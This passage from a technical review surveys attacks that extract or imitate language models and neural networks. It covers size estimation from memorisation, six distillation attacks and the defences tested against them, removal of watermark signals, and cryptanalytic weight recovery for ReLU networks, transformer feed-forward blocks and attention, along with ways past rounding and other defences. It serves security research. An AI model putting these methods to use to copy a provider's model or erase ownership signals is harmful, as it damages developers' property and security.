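The researchers ran all these tests on open models, using hardware they controlled and sending one request at a time. A commercial service handles many customers at once, and a model that reasons before answering adds a delay that varies with how much it reasons. The first stage would not work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude, which return no logprobs. Claude also caps the temperature at 1.

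NightVision needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² tokens per target, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. Carlini and colleagues spent at most $800 to find a hidden dimension. In Ellis and colleagues' comparison, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method to get within 30% of the hidden dimension. The timing stage uses only 10 million tokens, which would cost $10 at the same price.

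The number of samples is also a practical obstacle. Sending 20,000 prompts a million times each produces 20 billion answers. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 answers per request, so this would take about 156 million requests on a model that supports the setting. Ellis and colleagues suggest that better prompts or an entirely different attack might be cheaper.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

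An attacker who receives only text can still estimate a model's size from how much it has memorised. Ellis and colleagues describe one such method, from Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Li asks a model obscure factual questions that it could not answer by reasoning. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so Li can estimate the model's size by comparing its share of correct answers with those of open models of known size.

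*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates model size using famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić gives a model passages of different lengths from works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks whether it predicts the next word. Larger models tend to be right more often. Almost every developer's training data includes these texts, so differences between models should depend less on what each was trained on. He also measures accuracy on little-known texts and subtracts it from accuracy on the famous ones, to separate memorisation from general skill at predicting words.

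This gives hundreds of measurements per model. Nikolić combines them into a single score, z, by finding the weighted combination that varies most from model to model. He then fits a curve to open models:

size = A · exp(B · z)

Each equal increase in the score therefore multiplies the estimated size by the same factor. The curve fitted 19 open models well (R² = 0.95), but because the fit uses the logarithm of size, estimates for individual models can still be far off.

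Nikolić also compares pairs of models directly across all the texts to judge which is larger. This second test had precision and recall of about 90% on the open models. He takes the higher result from the two methods as a lower limit on the target's size. This limit was correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tried.

He also applied the methods to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The results generally put each company's larger and smaller models in the expected order. The lower limits for some developers' models rose considerably from one generation to the next, while those for others stayed within a narrow range.

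These limits assume that popular texts appear about equally often in every developer's training data, and that size affects memorisation more than anything else does. A model trained not to recite books would look smaller than it is, so the lower limit would still be true but less informative. The limit could be wrong if the texts appeared unusually often in a model's training data, because the model could then look larger than it is. Nikolić acknowledges that if models differed mainly in how long their developers trained them, the score would measure training time instead of size.

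Despite this uncertainty, memorisation tests can be used on models that NightVision's first stage cannot be used on, because the tests need only text. They estimate the total number of parameters but do not show how the developer arranged them into layers.

### Imitation through text alone

An attacker who sees only a model's text output can estimate the model's size or train another model to imitate it. Only imitation gives the attacker a working substitute, and neither method recovers the weights. An attacker who knew the depth and hidden dimension of Llama 3.1 8B could work out roughly how many weights it has, but not their values. Imitation produces a model with different weights and often a different size.

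*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six imitation attacks under the same conditions. Each attack could send 1,000 queries to the target, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the copy started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The study measured the copy's accuracy on six tests, including mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and how closely its answers to open-ended questions resembled the target's.

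| Attack | How it trains the copy | Average accuracy | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | On pairs of answers from the target and the copy | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | On answers extracted from the target's text | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | On answers to generated and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | On comparisons between the target's answers and the copy's own | 57.41% | 0.289 |
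| GAD | Against a second model that judges the responses | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, did about as well as any of the others. Model Leeching matched its accuracy but produced answers that looked very different from the target's. The copy was already capable before the attack, so not all of its accuracy came from imitation.

Sending more queries did not reliably help. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, SODA's rose slightly, and the other two attacks they tested became less accurate. SeqKD's and SODA's answers also became much less similar to the target's.

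The researchers then tested ten defences, this time with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the target and a 7-billion-parameter one as the copy. None worked reliably against every attack. Systems that look for suspicious queries could detect QEDKS, which generates its questions from templates, but mostly missed SeqKD, which takes its questions from an ordinary collection. ADS, which alters answers to make them less useful for training, weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA. Trace Rewriting worked more consistently but reduced the copy's performance only modestly.

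Other defences are meant to prove afterwards that someone has copied the model. Three of them hide a statistical signal in the target's answers, which a copy trained on those answers is meant to inherit, but the signal often did not appear in the copy. A fourth, DuFFin, leaves the answers unchanged and tests the suspect model with diagnostic questions, but it could not consistently tell copies from unrelated models.

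An attacker can also try to remove a hidden signal by rewriting the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tested paraphrasing the answers and translating them into French and back. Both methods weakened the signal from a defence called Radioactivity, but also made the copied model worse. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 58.05% to 56.05% and its similarity to the target from 0.377 to 0.173. Translation lowered them further, to 48.62% and 0.088.

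## Small networks and isolated transformer blocks, and why whole language models are out of reach

No attack on a commercial API has recovered weights below a language model's last layer. Researchers have reached deeper layers only in experiments where the attacker has much better access, and can usually send any numbers as input and see the outputs at high precision. In these experiments, they have recovered every layer of small ReLU networks, as well as single transformer blocks taken from real language models.

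### How bends reveal the weights of a ReLU network

Each unit in a ReLU network either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so the network computes a piecewise linear function that bends wherever a unit switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses these bends to work out the weights.

Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

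f(x) = ReLU(2x − 2) + 3 · ReLU(3 − x)

| Input | Units switched on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Second | 9 − 3x | −3 |
| 1 to 3 | Both | 7 − x | −1 |
| Above 3 | First | 2x − 2 | 2 |

The attacker sees only the outputs, but can measure the slope anywhere by querying two inputs close together. The slope is −3 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, so there must be a bend in between. The graph's straight segments at these two points, if extended, would meet at x = 1, at a height of 6. The network also outputs 6 there, which indicates a single bend. If the attacker had compared x = 0 with x = 4, the extended segments would have met at x = 2.2, at a height of 2.4, but the network outputs 4.8 there. This mismatch means the interval contains several bends, so the attacker splits it and searches each part.

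The bend is at x = 1, so the first unit's input is zero there and its bias must be minus its weight. The slope rises by 2 at the bend, so the outgoing weight times the absolute value of the incoming weight is 2. It doesn't matter whether the two factors are 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, because ReLU units have a scaling symmetry.

If the network has several inputs, the attacker measures the change of slope along each of them at the same bend, which gives all the unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. For a unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1), the changes are in the ratio 1 to −2.

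The sign of that factor is harder to find. ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) bend at the same place and by the same amount, but the first is on to the right of the bend and the second to the left. In the example, the attacker can find the signs from the slope at the far left. It would be 0 if neither unit were on there, −2 if only the first were, −3 if only the second were and −5 if both were. The attacker measures −3, so only the second unit is on there. Two units give four combinations to check, and each further unit doubles the number.

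### Recovering one layer after another

In a deeper network, the attacker finds bends from every layer mixed together. A first-layer unit yields the same weights wherever the attacker measures its bend, while bends from deeper layers yield inconsistent weights, so the attacker keeps the weights that recur. Once the first layer's weights and signs are known, the attacker can calculate that layer's output and repeat the process on the second layer.

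At any input, about half the units in the previous layer are off, so the attacker can't measure the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore has to combine measurements from several bends of the same unit. Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues added a step that refines each recovered layer before the attack moves to the next.

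The attack can find signs efficiently only in networks that narrow enough from layer to layer for the attacker to push each unit's input up or down separately. In other networks, the attacker has to try every combination of signs, which is infeasible for a layer of 256 units because there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the signs of most units one at a time. Starting at a unit's bend, they nudge the network's input in two opposite directions, chosen to affect this unit strongly and the others weakly. In one direction the unit is off and blocks the change. In the other it is on and passes the change through, which usually moves the output more. Comparing the two directions at about 200 points per unit reliably gives the sign in most cases. On a network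 with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.2 million parameters, their methods found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

The experiment started from weights already known up to sign, so it was not a full extraction of 1.2 million parameters. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that the earlier team had not tested the recovery of the weights themselves. The team had assumed this step would take relatively little time, but it turned out to be the main bottleneck.

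*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explained why attacks had stalled after the third layer. In deeper layers, the attacker's equations often did not determine all the weights, and the attack returned wrong values. Bends from still deeper layers were also sometimes consistent enough with one another to be mistaken for units of the current layer. After fixing both problems, the researchers ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each.

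| Attack | Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 784 | Eight layers of 8 | 6,793 | About 300 million |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 3,072 | Eight layers of 8 | 25,178 | About 930 million |

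Deeper networks take far more queries to extract. The network with one hidden layer took about 30 queries per parameter, and the smaller of the two eight-layer networks took about 44,000. The deeper networks were also recovered less completely. Liu and colleagues recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output, but over 90% of all the weights in these networks are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and they missed up to 15% in some deeper layers. Missing weights affected the output for about a quarter of the inputs in the region they tested. On the rest, the copies were accurate to within 0.04%.

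When the researchers doubled the width to 16 units, the attack broke down at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 units, and those imprecisely. They name rounding errors in computer arithmetic as the main remaining limit on full extraction.

### Recovering weights from labels alone

An attacker with label-only access can't measure the slopes of a network's output, but can trace its decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches on or off. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used the boundary to extract networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. Their method applied only to limited kinds of network, and the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size.

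In 2025, Nicholas Carlini, Adi Shamir and three colleagues proposed a label-only attack for deeper networks that they said would run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The attack relies on observing each unit switch between on and off, and in trained networks they found units that were on for almost every input. Such a unit hardly ever produces a bend, yet its weights affect every later layer. Finding an input that switches it off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, and ignoring the unit introduces errors that stop the attack.

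Researchers disagree about how common these units are. Carlini's team had called them rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained networks. Ito and colleagues have the stronger case for deep networks, because they measured how often units switched at increasing depth. They also proposed inferring the missing weights from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy is correct as long as the stuck units stay on, which they almost always do. So an attacker may still get a nearly perfect copy with reasonable effort, even where exact recovery would take exponentially many queries.

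Finding signs remained difficult in practice. Carlini's team had tested this step on trained networks with access to their internals. They later demonstrated a complete attack using only labels, but on a network with artificially constructed weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presents a method that reuses measurements from the earlier steps and usually needs no more queries. It compares the unit's weights with the directions of the decision boundary on either side of a bend, because the match varies more on the side where the unit is on. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, about 50 bends per unit were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right.

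With this method, they extracted networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs made of random numbers. This figure does not directly measure how often they would agree on real images.

### The conditions these attacks need

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many units are in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for ReLU networks with raw-output access. The attacker guesses the width of a layer and continues the attack. If the guess is three units too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

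The attacker must also be able to send arbitrary real numbers. Liu and colleagues searched inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, and locating a bend requires very small steps. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would allow neither that range nor such small steps. Finally, the target usually has to compute in 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of extraction from a chip's power consumption, rules out these attacks for its own targets, larger image networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

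### Feed-forward blocks from transformers

Most current language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU. These functions have no sharp bends, but their curvature also carries information about the weights. If each output of a block is a sum of terms a·φ(w·x), where φ is the activation function, its matrix of second derivatives is a sum of terms a·φ″(w·x)·wwᵀ. Each unit contributes a multiple of wwᵀ, where w is its own weight vector. The block's outputs combine these matrices in different proportions, so an attacker who measures enough combinations can try to separate them.

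Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, did this on small transformers trained to classify photographs. They queried a feed-forward block directly and saw its raw outputs. Their method needs 2d² + 1 queries for a block with d inputs, or 8,193 for the 64 inputs in their models. A block with 4,096 inputs would need about 34 million.

The attack recovered the directions of the first layer's weight vectors, but not their lengths or signs. The average match was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, where 1 would be perfect. The GELU figure corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, which is much less precise than the ReLU attacks. The researchers then held these directions fixed and trained the other parameters of a substitute block on further queries, which is closer to imitation than to parameter recovery. With the substitute in place,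 the classifier made the same prediction as the original on more than 92% of images.

Language models such as Llama and Qwen use a more complicated design, the gated block:

y = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

A bias-free GLU feed-forward block multiplies its input by two matrices, applies an activation function σ to one result, multiplies the two results together unit by unit (⊙), and multiplies the product by a third matrix. Shi and Fu (2026) recovered such blocks by querying them at both x and −x (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*).

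The attack first uses curvature to find candidate directions for the rows of W_g. Half the difference between the outputs at x and −x does not depend on the signs of these rows, so the attack can use it to find their lengths and how they combine with the other two matrices. It then uses half the sum of the outputs to find the signs. For a single SiLU unit with all other weights equal to 1, half the sum is x²/2 if the gate weight is 1 and −x²/2 if it is −1. The attack can estimate all the signs together by solving linear equations, which avoids the search through combinations that limited the 2020 attack.

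Shi and Fu tested blocks with weights from published models, first in high-precision arithmetic:

| Model | Part of the block tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, six layers | All 1,024 inputs, 128 outputs | Median output error below 0.001% |
| Llama | 256 input coordinates | All 8,192 gate directions recovered |
| Gemma | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | Median output error below 1% |

In four tests at the lower precisions that models normally use, the median output error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no run reproduced every stored weight. The attacker knew the block's dimensions, its activation function and the format of its stored weights.

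### Attention

The evidence on extracting attention is mainly mathematical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The paper simplifies the head to a matrix W, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which turns tokens into a numerical output.

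With only one token in the input, that token gets all the attention weight, so d queries reveal v. With two tokens, softmax reduces to the same formula as logistic regression. The attacker can invert it to get a linear equation in the entries of W, much as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2016. The whole attack takes d + d² queries.

Real models use many heads and add up their results. If two heads distribute their attention identically, only the sum of their v vectors affects the output, so no query can separate them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and prove that the rest can be recovered. Their attack repeats one token a varying number of times. Each head responds differently to the number of repetitions, so the attacker can work out each head's contribution from the total. For H heads, this takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about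 2.1 billion for 32 heads and 4,096 dimensions.

Both proofs assume the attacker can use any vector of real numbers as a token. They also allow for small errors in the outputs under certain conditions, but Kim and Kim show that there is no fixed limit on how much two very similar attention heads can magnify these errors.

### Rounding, noise and trained-in defences

A provider could round its outputs to hide the small differences that these attacks measure. In the two-unit example, the output falls from 5.5 to 5.49 between x = 1.5 and x = 1.51, and rounding to one decimal place hides the change. Between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5, the output falls from 5.5 to 4.5, so the attacker can still calculate the slope of −1. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that an attack by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja defeats rounding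 by measuring over longer intervals.

Rounding and random noise substantially weakened Hasan and Vassilev's attack on smooth blocks at its original settings, but a larger step brought the average match back up to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise. Returning only labels is a stricter defense, though label-only attacks have overcome it for small networks.

Another defence, Kurian and Aysu's TraintoDefend, trains pairs of units to have similar weights, so that they should switch at nearly the same inputs and be hard to tell apart. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks did not succeed within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues found that units with similar weights often still switch at separate inputs. The old attack failed because it grouped measurements from different units whenever enough of their weights matched. Replacing that rule with one that compares all the visible weights and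 the bias raised recovery of the protected first layer, up to sign, from 0% to 100% on six small networks.

None of these tests covers a provider that limits or monitors queries. Either measure could be a serious obstacle to attacks on deep networks, which need hundreds of millions of queries.

### The five obstacles to extracting a language model

In their 2024 work on OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the ReLU attacks do not scale to production language models. Later research has made the most progress on activation functions. Shi and Fu's method works on the gated blocks of current models, and they describe work by Asselineau and colleagues that extends the ReLU attacks to ordinary networks with GELU and SiLU.

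Progress on the transformer's other components has been more limited. Kim and Kim prove that attention is recoverable in theory, and extend the proof to a single layer of attention followed by a simple ReLU block, without normalisation. Transformers also have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. Hasan and Vassilev note that an attacker who chose the block's input can subtract it, but an attacker who can query only the whole model does not know what the block received.

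The networks extracted so far are still far smaller than whole language models. Shi and Fu's Llama test recovered directions made up of about 2.1 million numbers, which is large compared with earlier work, but they had direct access to the block and so did not have to recover the layers before it. Attacks that work through a network layer by layer have recovered eight hidden layers of eight units each, while gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,880.

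Limited precision is a smaller problem than it was in 2024 because longer steps can overcome some rounding and noise. It still prevents exact recovery of stored weights, and small errors in one layer can make the next one unrecoverable. The most restrictive commercial APIs now return no numerical outputs.

A customer can still send only tokens and can't move a token's vector slightly in a chosen direction, which rules out the inputs that the attacks on feed-forward blocks and attention all require. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that direct access to a block could arise when a service splits a model between several machines or lets customers call its parts separately, but an ordinary chat API does neither.

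An attacker using such an API would have to find text that makes the earlier layers produce the desired vector, then work backwards through the later layers to find the block's response. Both tasks seem to require weights that the attacker has not yet recovered. Shi and Fu say that deriving a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". The attack on the last layer avoided both tasks because it did not need to control the hidden vectors, and no layers came after the one it targeted.
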